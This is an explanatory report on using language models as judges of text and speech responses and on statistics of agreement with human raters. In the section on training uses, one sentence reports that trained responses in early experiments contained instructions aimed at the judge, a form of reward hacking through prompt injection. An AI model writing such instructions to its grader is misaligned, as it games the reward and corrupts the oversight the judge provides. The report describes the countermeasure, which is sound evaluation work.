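# Agreement between LLM judges and human raters on text and speech responses

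## How a language model is used to rate responses

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Chatbots and voice assistants built on these models answer open questions, such as how to word a complaint, what a blood test result means, or whether to repot a fern in winter. These questions have no answer key, so developers have long paid people to read or listen to responses and say how good each one is, or which of two is better. Other language models now do much of this work. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", which is now its common name. In this report, a "judge" is a model that evaluates responses and a "rater" is a person who does so.

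Earlier automatic measures were simpler. Most count the words that a response shares with a reference answer, which works badly when two good answers can share very few words. Word matching can also fail on short factual answers. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a text-matching test unfairly marked down one company's models for using British and Canadian conventions, because the answer key wrote dates in the American format. A language model judge can in principle recognise the same date in either order.

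### One rating from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's chat assistant about a missing parcel, and the developer has two versions of the assistant to choose between. Each version writes a reply. A short script then pastes the customer's message, both replies and some written criteria into a template, and sends the result to the judge. An invented example:

> Compare two replies to a shop customer. The better reply is accurate, tells the customer what to do next and makes no promise the shop may have to break. Ignore the length and order of the replies. The customer wrote, "My parcel says delivered but it isn't here." Reply A is "So sorry! Your refund is on its way." Reply B is "Please check with your neighbours. If it hasn't turned up by tomorrow, send us your order number and we'll ask the courier to trace it." Explain your choice briefly, then finish with A, B or tie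 in the form {"verdict": "..."}.

The judge might return this:

> Reply A promises a refund before anyone has looked at the order. Reply B gives the customer two things to do. {"verdict": "B"}

The script reads the last few characters, adds one to B's tally and moves on to the next customer's message. After a few hundred messages, the developer has a win rate.

The verdict has a fixed format so that a script can extract it without interpreting the surrounding prose. Zheng and colleagues asked for a letter inside double square brackets. Other studies make any output except the verdict impossible. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) restricted its judge to the single letter A or B and set the judge's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero. The explanation usually comes before the verdict because a language model writes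 its output in order, so only reasoning it has already written can affect the choice. The written reasoning may not give the real grounds for the verdict.

Most of the skill in using a language model as a judge is in writing the prompt template. The default template in Zheng and colleagues' study tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour a response for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. Such warnings do not reliably work, so careful users run each comparison twice with the responses swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same response wins both times and call anything else a tie. Some templates also include worked examples with correct verdicts, which make every prompt longer and more expensive. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation across two prompts, the judge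 had trouble finding the earlier reply that the user was referring to, so they went back to showing the whole conversation in one prompt.

### Pairs, scores, references and panels

The parcel example is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single response, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' template and from 0 to 9 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Verga and colleagues write a pointwise score as *J*(*a*) and a pairwise verdict as *J*(*a*, *b*), where *J* is the judge and *a* and *b* are responses.

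Comparing every pair of 13 systems takes 78 comparisons per question, or 156 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while pointwise scoring takes 13 scores. But a judge may give two responses the same score of 8 even when most people would easily prefer one. Zheng and colleagues also expect absolute scores to drift more than pairwise verdicts when a newer model replaces the judge.

A plain "tie" can mean that both responses are good or that both are bad. *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives both human raters and LLM judges four options: the first response is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. They pass or fail each response on its own before comparing the two.

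A stricter variant of pointwise scoring uses a rubric, which *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a list of criteria that each get a yes or a no, in place of one overall impression. The list can differ from question to question, as it does in OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, where the rubric for a given case might require a good response to name the medicine and the dose. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used a more traditional method in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, scoring every answer to Rwandan health workers' questions from 1 to 5 on the same eleven general criteria.

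If a question has a right answer, the prompt can include it so that the judge scores against a reference, *J*(*a*, *r*). This helps because wrong answers in the prompt can mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of answers to ten maths problems in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out the problem first cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt, without the candidate answers, and then using that solution as the reference cut them to 3, which shows that the reference need not come from a person.

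A panel has several judges rate the same response. In Verga and colleagues' version, three small models from three companies score the response independently. "Correct" or "incorrect" verdicts are combined by majority vote, while scores from 1 to 5 are averaged because three judges with five options often produce no majority. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts a piece of database code only if every judge approves it, which makes sense where accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. Judges can also confer before they score, but this has risks. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary of a patient's records that one model, working alone, scored 3 out of 5 for organisation because one event was out of place. When copies of the same model discussed the summary, they quickly agreed on a 5.

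Different models often make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for using a panel of them as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and estimated that together they carried about as much information as two independent votes. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be.

### Where the human labels come from

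Checking whether a judge rates responses as people do requires ratings from people, and human raters can come from very different groups.

Crowd workers are members of the public whom researchers recruit and pay online. For *Ready to Speak* (2026), listeners recruited through the site Prolific rated short clips of synthetic speech on a slider from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the ratings of the 14 people who passed their quality checks. Experts cost more and are harder to find, and studies differ in whom they count as one. Williams and colleagues used six clinicians, while Zheng and colleagues used 58 "expert-level" labellers, mostly graduate students, who each compared answers to at least 20 questions.

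Some human ratings come from users who vote on their own conversations. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues launched, a visitor asks two unnamed models the same question, reads both answers and votes, and only then learns which models they were. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. Unlike hired raters, these voters know what they wanted from the answer. But only one person votes on each conversation, so the votes alone cannot show whether a second person would have agreed.

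The labels also depend on what raters see and what researchers ask them. Verga and colleagues showed raters one anonymous answer at a time and asked only whether it contained the meaning of the reference answer, so that taste in style would not affect the labels. Labels for speech can measure something quite different from what they are supposed to. For one test set in *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted written Chatbot Arena conversations to audio with a speech synthesiser but kept the original votes, which came from people who had only read the text. For another set, SpeakBench, four raters listened to spoken responses from 13 systems to 82 instructions, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper, and made 508 comparisons. Chandra and colleagues later had one student relabel all of SpeakBench, giving separate verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery (how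 something is said, including tone, emotion, pace, emphasis and pitch) before the overall one.

### Three ways to judge a spoken response

A user might tell a voice assistant, "I passed my driving test, sixth try," and the assistant might answer, "Well done, you must be so proud." The same words are congratulation in a warm voice but mockery in a slow, flat drawl with a heavy stress on "so".

**A transcript judge** is an ordinary text model that rates a transcript of the recording, produced by speech recognition software. *SageLM* (2025) describes this as the widely adopted way to evaluate models that take in speech and answer in speech. Its appeal is that it works with any text judge and every template described above. However, the transcript contains only the words, sometimes with recognition errors. The kind and cruel replies have identical transcripts, so nothing in the input could lead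 the judge to score them differently. When Chandra and colleagues asked a transcript judge about voice quality and delivery anyway, they instructed it in the prompt to make its best guess.

**An audio judge** receives the recording itself. The model converts the sound into numerical units and processes them together with the written instructions, so a drawl or a stressed word can affect the verdict. Some detail may still be lost in the conversion. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that Audio Flamingo compresses clips of any length into a small set of units. A model can also receive a tone of voice without using it. To guard against one form of this problem, Manakul and colleagues tell the judge to rank a voice that sounds excited above a flat voice that says it is excited. They also tried using separate prompts for the words, the delivery and the technical quality of the speech, then taking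 a majority vote.

**A feature-description judge** is a text model that reads the transcript together with a written summary of acoustic measurements. In Chandra and colleagues' system, TRACE, separate programs analyze each recording and produce a structured file containing the transcript, scores for emotions such as "happy" or "angry", similarity to various accents, estimated sound quality from 1 to 5, pitch, loudness, and speaking rate with and without pauses. The judge gives separate verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery, and a fixed rule combines them. On SpeakBench, for instance, the content verdict determines the result, and the other two are used only to break ties.

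For the driving-test reply, such a judge would receive warm words along with a low, level pitch and a slow speaking rate, and might interpret the combination as sarcasm or tiredness. The summary is coarse. The example file that Chandra and colleagues print has 20 pitch readings for a 26-word response and doesn't match readings to words, so the stress on "so" would be very hard to recover. If the emotion program wrongly labels the drawl "happy", the judge has no recording to check the label against. The advantage of this design is that a person can inspect everything the judge was given, because it is all in writing.

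### What the ratings are for, and why cost decides so much

The most visible use of LLM judges is in benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models. MT-bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-part questions, and a model's result is the average of the judge's 160 scores for its answers. Leaderboards rank models by such results. Some save money by comparing each model only with a single baseline model. Arena-Hard, for example, has a judge compare each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena with the baseline's answers.

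LLM judges are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, the responses are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, which has learned from human preferences, but it can also come from a prompted judge. *Open Rubric System* (2026) is one of several projects that turn verdicts on written criteria into rewards. A flaw in the judge does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score, even when the score is undeserved. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* adds rules to its judge's prompt against responses that contain instructions aimed at the judge, which had appeared in early experiments.

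Language models are also used to evaluate safety and to monitor products after release. *LALM-as-a-Judge* tests judges that look for unsafe content in spoken conversations. Williams and colleagues argue that a medical assistant needs checking for as long as it runs, because a model may answer the same question safely one day and unsafely the next. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* proposes a panel of judges to continuously monitor summaries of patient records. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which is also about monitoring, argues that panels usually average their members' ratings, which hides disagreements that could mark cases for closer attention.

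Rating responses with a language model costs much less than paying people to do it, and can be much faster. Williams and colleagues paid clinicians $9.17 per response, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive of their five model judges. In Croxford and colleagues' study, clinicians took around ten minutes to assess a summary of a patient's records, while the best model judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) puts the cost of marking errors in 1,000 generated texts at about $500 for crowd workers and $3.60 for a model. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used 242 hours of human raters' time, some of it valued at $1,000 an hour, for an estimated total of $48,500.

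LLM judges work faster than human listeners, so researchers can rate more kinds of recordings. Baroudi and colleagues' three listeners spent about 12 hours in total telling real voices from cloned ones, all in recordings of meetings. The researchers used a judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to cover audiobooks, acted emotional dialogue and air-traffic radio as well. The price of judging speech depends mostly on whether the judge processes audio, because audio input is expensive. Using GPT-4o, Chandra and colleagues spent $12.53 to run an audio judge on SpeakBench, $4.16 for the feature-description judge and $2.76 for the transcript judge.

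Using a language model as a judge reduces the rating work people have to do but never eliminates it, since someone still has to check the judge against human raters. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a panel of three models to score outputs because expert doctors could not have scored them all. It still needed 300 scores from expert panels, first to compare with the models' scores and later to calibrate them.

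## Measures of agreement between raters

Researchers check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with human raters' verdicts on the same responses and summarizing the agreement as a number. Half a dozen such measures are in common use. They capture different aspects of agreement, so the same verdicts can show 84% agreement on one measure and barely better than chance on another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

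Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it does not account for chance. Two raters who pass or fail responses by tossing coins will agree half the time on average.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The chance term, *p*ₑ, depends on how often each rater uses each label. If two raters agree on 84 of 100 responses and each passes 50, they would both pass 25% of responses by chance and both fail 25%. *p*ₑ is then 0.5, and kappa is 0.34 / 0.5, or 0.68. If they still agree on 84 responses but each passes 90, they would both pass 81% by chance and both fail 1%. *p*ₑ is then 0.82, and kappa is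 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11.

| | Each rater passes 50 | Each rater passes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 42 | 82 |
| Both fail | 42 | 2 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many researchers treat the low figure as a malfunction. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which is about extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, describes its own low kappas as a textbook case. When nearly all ratings fall into one category, chance agreement comes close to observed agreement, and small changes in either can swing kappa widely, even below zero, so kappas from small samples need caution. The 0.11 in the table still reflects real disagreement about which responses are bad. Of the 18 responses in the right-hand column that at least one rater failed, the two raters agreed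 on only 2. The 84% is the right number for estimating how often two raters will return the same verdict, but it is badly misleading for anyone who relies on raters to catch bad responses.

Kappa is uninformative when one side gives every item the same label. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on RewardBench, a set of pairs that each contain a better and a worse response. The standard loading script always puts the better response first, so the correct verdict is always "A". A judge that picks A on 95% of the pairs then has observed and chance agreement of 95% each, so its kappa is 0, as is every other judge's. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

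Some researchers replace kappa with statistics that react less to lopsided labels. One is PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa), which sets chance agreement at 50% for two labels and gives 0.68 for both columns of the table. Another, Gwet's AC1, uses a chance term that shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, and gives 0.68 for the left column and 0.80 for the right. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, report both in place of kappa because their human labels are skewed. These statistics are steadier than kappa, but the 0.80 alone does not show that the raters agreed on only 2 failures out of 18. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) more cautiously reports percent agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. Printing the full table of counts is better still and requires only four numbers.

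Papers often describe kappa values with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, notes that researchers do not all accept the cut-offs for these words. The table shows one reason to doubt them, since the same 84% agreement would get very different labels in the two columns.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa needs exactly two raters who have both labelled everything. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, and it allows for gaps where someone skipped an item. Its formula counts disagreement instead of agreement:

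α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed within items and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. For pass-or-fail labels, any mismatch counts as 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, the distance between 4 and 5 can count for less than the distance between 1 and 5.

When two raters use two labels and no ratings are missing, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, although James describes them as equivalent. They differ because alpha pools the raters' labels before calculating chance agreement. In the lopsided example above, alpha is 0.12 and kappa is 0.11.

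Alpha has the same problem with base rates. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies "yes" or "no". On a question about commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time on average, with an alpha of 0.37. On a question about fiscal policy, they agreed 88% of the time, but alpha was 0.73. Very few of the commercial texts were a "yes", so changing one label out of 100 can change alpha a lot. On a third question, whether a text used emotive rhetoric, the coders agreed 53% of the time and alpha was −0.02. Alpha was low there because the coders agreed about as often as they would by chance, not because one label was rare.

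Alpha for a large group can also mask one poor rater. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the language model to the pool of human annotators and computes alpha for the mixed group. With three people and one model, the model is in 3 of the 6 pairs, so a poor model would lower alpha noticeably. With ten people, it is in only 10 of 55 pairs, so a poor model would lower alpha less and could go unnoticed.

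### Scores on a scale

Plain kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by giving partial credit for near misses. For longer or continuous scales, researchers mostly use three other measures. Their differences show in a hypothetical case where a rater scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

**Spearman correlation** compares only the order. If no scores are tied, it is

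ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. The judge and the rater put the four responses in the same order, so ρ is a perfect 1. The correlation misses the fact that the judge is a full point more generous. If the pass mark is 4, the rater passes one response and the judge passes two.

**Mean absolute error** is the average gap between the two scores, ignoring its direction. Here it is 1 point. Unlike Spearman correlation, it reflects how far a judge's scores are consistently above the raters' scores. But it can be low even when a judge gives every response the same score. If raters give 80 responses a 4, ten a 3 and ten a 5, a judge that gives every response a 4 has a mean absolute error of only 0.2.

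**The intraclass correlation (ICC)** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover noise)

Rater variance comes from some raters being stricter than others. The formula above is the "absolute agreement" version of the ICC, which gives 0.77 for the four responses. The "consistency" version leaves out rater variance and gives 1, so an ICC is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't name the version. The ICC also depends on which responses are in the test. If item variance is 1 and all other variance adds up to 0.5, the ICC is 0.67. If only the better responses are kept and item variance falls to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.33, even though the raters haven't become any worse.

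*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests reporting the ICC and the mean absolute error together for continuous scores, which is sensible because the two measures fail in different ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against treating correlation and agreement as interchangeable. A judge could rank medical summaries in the same order as doctors and still approve summaries that the doctors would reject.

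### Human-human agreement as a yardstick

Whether 70% agreement between an LLM judge and human raters is good depends on how often people agree with each other, so the usual benchmark is human-human agreement on the same items.

Suppose every response has a true label, pass or fail. Three raters and a judge each get it right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and the judge agrees with any one rater at the same rate. A majority vote of the three raters is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so it is right more often than any single rater, 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. The judge agrees with the majority 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 74% of the time.

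| What counts as a match for the judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same verdict as one rater | 68% |
| Same verdict as the majority of three raters | 74% |
| Same verdict as at least one of three raters | 89% |

The judge is exactly as accurate as a rater in every row. A paper that put the 74% beside a human-human figure of 68% would make the judge look better than people. A fair comparison would put a person in the judge's place and compare that person with the majority of three other raters, which also gives 74%. Counting the person's own vote in the majority would raise the figure to 84% and make the judge look worse than people.

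The same verdicts can produce very different agreement rates, depending on the measure. Li and colleagues describe a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so human-human agreement is not a ceiling, though it is commonly treated as one. In the example above, the raters agree with each other 68% of the time, but a judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with a single rater 77% of the time. Agreement is higher with a very good judge because nearly all the mistakes are the rater's, whereas a second rater would add more mistakes.

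*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used a simulation to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with odds that depended on a single number attached to each item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the average kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The model's agreement was higher because it had learned which label was more likely and gave it every time, without the annotators' random variation.

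In a further experiment, Richie and colleagues let the annotators use a second number that the model did not have. When that number mattered enough, the model's agreement with the annotators fell below their agreement with each other. Similarly, if human raters consider tone of voice when rating a spoken response, a judge that has only the transcript lacks information they use.

The 68% and 74% also depend on the mistakes being independent, and they rarely are. Suppose the judge and raters all get the same one response in ten wrong, for example because it is a confident, well-written answer with a wrong fact in it. On the rest they make independent mistakes, just often enough to keep each one's overall accuracy at 80%. Any two of them now agree on 82% of responses, up from 68%, although none has become more accurate. Half of the increase comes from shared mistakes and half from shared correct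 verdicts, because when mistakes fall on the same responses, more responses are left that both get right. If the judge and raters instead tended to err on different responses, agreement would fall below 68%, and could go as low as 60%.

Mistakes can also cluster because some items are harder. If every rater is 95% accurate on two-thirds of the responses and guesses on the rest, overall accuracy is again 80%, and agreement is 77%. Nakamura and colleagues found this kind of clustering when they compared 13 language models with one held-back coder at a time. On the seven tasks where the coders were more reliable, the models matched the held-back coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% of the time when they did not. The models also disagreed with one another far more on the texts that people disagreed on.

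The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions, and that a mismatch with a human label should not automatically count as the model's error. The evidence supports this for hard cases but is less informative about easy ones, because people and models that miss the same things will agree with each other and look reliable.

A judge can also match human agreement more easily when that agreement is low. On the seven tasks where the three coders were less reliable, their alpha with each other averaged 0.28, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.29 and 0.44 against them. But the coders had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. When they rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and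 several models also improved, to between 0.54 and 0.64. A judge that matches human agreement may therefore have matched people working from vague instructions.

### Averaging over several raters

Averaging ratings makes them more reliable because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, in the sense of a single-rater ICC, the average of *k* raters has reliability

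*k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

The formula follows from the ICC. Averaging over *k* raters keeps the variance between items the same and divides all other variance by *k*. If a single rater's reliability *r* were 0.3, which would be poor, the reliability of the average would rise quickly with the first few added raters and then more slowly.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
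| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

From the same data, a study with ten raters could report an ICC of 0.30 for a typical rater or 0.81 for the average of all ten. James lists these as separate variants, written ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*k*) when the raters stand for a larger population. The 0.81 is the right one to report if the study uses the averages as its labels, but it is not evidence that any two raters agree.

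The choice between a single rater and an average also affects how high a judge's correlation can be. A judge that knew the true quality of every response would correlate at only about 0.55 with one of these raters, because the rater's scores are so noisy, but at 0.90 with the average of ten. These values are the square roots of the reliabilities, 0.30 and 0.81. A reader comparing two judges' correlations from different papers therefore needs to know how many raters contributed to each label.

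Like the majority vote, the formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If every rater slightly overrates long answers, the average of twenty ratings will be very reliable but still too high for long answers.

### Single responses and whole systems

Item-level agreement is how often the judge and the human rater give the same verdict on a single response or pair. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of systems matches the human ranking, often measured with a Spearman correlation. A judge can have very high system-level agreement even when its item-level agreement is poor.

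If raters prefer assistant A's response to assistant B's on 70% of questions, and a judge matches the raters 60% of the time whichever assistant they preferred, kappa is 0.17. The judge picks A on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of questions. This lead is small, but over enough questions the judge is likely to rank A above B, as the raters do.

| Questions | Chance that the judge puts A ahead overall |
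|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 500 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.98% |

Suppose a judge agrees with raters on 60% of individual questions, and ten assistants are each ahead of the next by the same margin. With 1,000 questions for each neighbouring pair, the judge would still put all ten in the right order about 95% of the time. Most failures would swap just one neighbouring pair, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

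A near-perfect ranking of assistants is weak evidence that a judge is reliable on a single response. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two assistants, but not for a hospital that uses the judge to decide which summaries a doctor should check.

The result in the table depends on the judge's mistakes not favouring either assistant. Suppose item-level agreement is still 60%, but the mistakes all favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers and the judge favours longer ones. In every 100 questions, the judge then agrees with the raters on all 30 where they preferred B, but on only 30 of the 70 where they preferred A. B wins by 70 to 30, and adding questions only makes this wrong result look more certain. Even at 75% agreement, mistakes that all favoured B would reverse the result.

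System-level correlations also rest on very few data points, because each system counts as one, however many questions it answers. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9. With four systems, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking exactly.

### How ties change the result

In a pairwise comparison, the judge or the rater may call a tie, so a measure of agreement needs a rule for handling ties. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses, choose a winner in 70 and call 30 ties. On the 70 pairs with a winner, the judge picks the same response 56 times, picks the other response 7 times and calls a tie 7 times. On the raters' 30 ties, the judge also calls a tie 6 times and picks a winner 24 times.

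| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count a tie as a third verdict | 62 of 100 | 62% |
| Give half credit when only one side says tie | 77.5 of 100 | 78% |
| Leave out pairs that the raters called ties | 56 of 70 | 80% |
| Leave out pairs that either side called a tie | 56 of 63 | 89% |

All four are defensible, but the reported agreement varies by 27 points depending on the choice. The last row is the highest because it lets the judge avoid hard pairs without penalty. A judge that called a tie on every pair except the easiest could score close to 100%.

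The choice matters for Norman and colleagues' main finding, that percent agreement makes judges look far better than kappa does. On MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues, the gap was 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85% agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues wrongly attribute the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement. Balanced labels keep chance agreement low, at 50% with two verdicts and 33% with three. At those levels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 to 0.77.

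Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the 85% excludes every pair that the raters called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. In the invented example, if wins are split evenly between first and second place, kappa is 0.64 on the 70 decided pairs and 0.42 on all 100. Comparing the 80% with the 0.42 would therefore attribute to chance a difference that is partly due to ties. Norman and colleagues are right that percent agreement needs a chance-corrected figure alongside it, but both figures should cover the same pairs.

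The meaning of a tie also depends on how the two answers differ. Zhao and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers, one with source citations and one plain, and checked many of the pairs with two human annotators. When the two answers have the same content, a tie is correct. In another 100 pairs, the plain answer was slightly more specific, but the annotators agreed that it was better in only one pair, so a tie there reflects a doubt that people share. In a third set of 100, the answer with citations was missing a step in its reasoning, and both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs, so a tie there means the judge missed a difference people can see. Some prompts that told judges to ignore citations produced more ties in this third set, even though the judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time.

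## Statistical theory of replacing and correcting human ratings

There is no settled threshold for how closely a judge must agree with human raters before it can replace them, so developers have to decide for themselves. They can also keep a few raters and use their labels to correct the judge's average score.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for deciding whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. At least three human raters label a random sample of responses, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same ones.

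1. Leave out one rater, say Ana. For each response, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as Ana, and the share who gave the same label as the judge. With numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
2. Count how often the judge matched the others at least as well as Ana did, and how often Ana matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count for both.
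3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's figure because the judge is cheaper, and test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Do the same for every other rater, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose that on 100 responses the judge is closer to the other raters 15 times, Ana is closer 20 times, and they tie 65 times. Ties count for both, so the judge's figure is 80% and Ana's is 85%. The judge beats Ana with an allowance of 20 points (p ≈ 0.007) but not with an allowance of 10 points (p ≈ 0.2). A judge can therefore count as beating a rater when it is slightly worse than her but much cheaper.

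Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts are more reliable and cost more. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A researcher who chooses ε after seeing the results can therefore often determine whether a model passes.

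The test also assumes that the other raters, taken together, are a good substitute for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge of pass-or-fail labels always returns the majority verdict. A judge that shares the raters' mistakes therefore scores better than one that spots them. Weak raters are also easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues tell researchers to report how well the raters agree.

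On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models from 2024 passed under some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the closest of the ten to everyday chatbot evaluation. But its 120 comparisons had only about two raters each, so leaving one out usually left only one person to compare against.

A pass can also be misleading. Experts scored the machine-written summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5, and for factual consistency they gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. Percent agreement has the same base-rate problem. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight.

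The test needs many labels from each rater, but crowd workers often rate only a few items, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing panels instead of individual raters. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items to estimate how much the difference varies by chance. By default, the judge passes if the results rule out a rise of more than 10% in disagreement (1 − alpha). Since the judge is in two of the panel's three pairs, it can pass while disagreeing with people roughly 15% more than they disagree with each other.

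Alpha corrects for chance, so a judge can no longer pass the test by giving every response the most common label. If three raters each mark 90% of responses as acceptable and their alpha is 0.5, replacing one of them with a judge that marks every response as acceptable lowers alpha to about 0.22.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 11 of which the earlier tests could not handle. Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best of five prompting methods for each combination. The second figure probably overstates the judges' performance, because nobody knows the best prompt in advance. Success depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough, but Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if the raters' alpha is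 below 0.2.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that fails such a test can still be useful if the developer knows how often it is wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. The responses it passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that slipped through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

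Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 50% of responses, the true rate is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. At that rate, about 429 of 1,000 responses are good, and the judge passes 386 of those and 114 of the 571 bad ones, for a total of 500.

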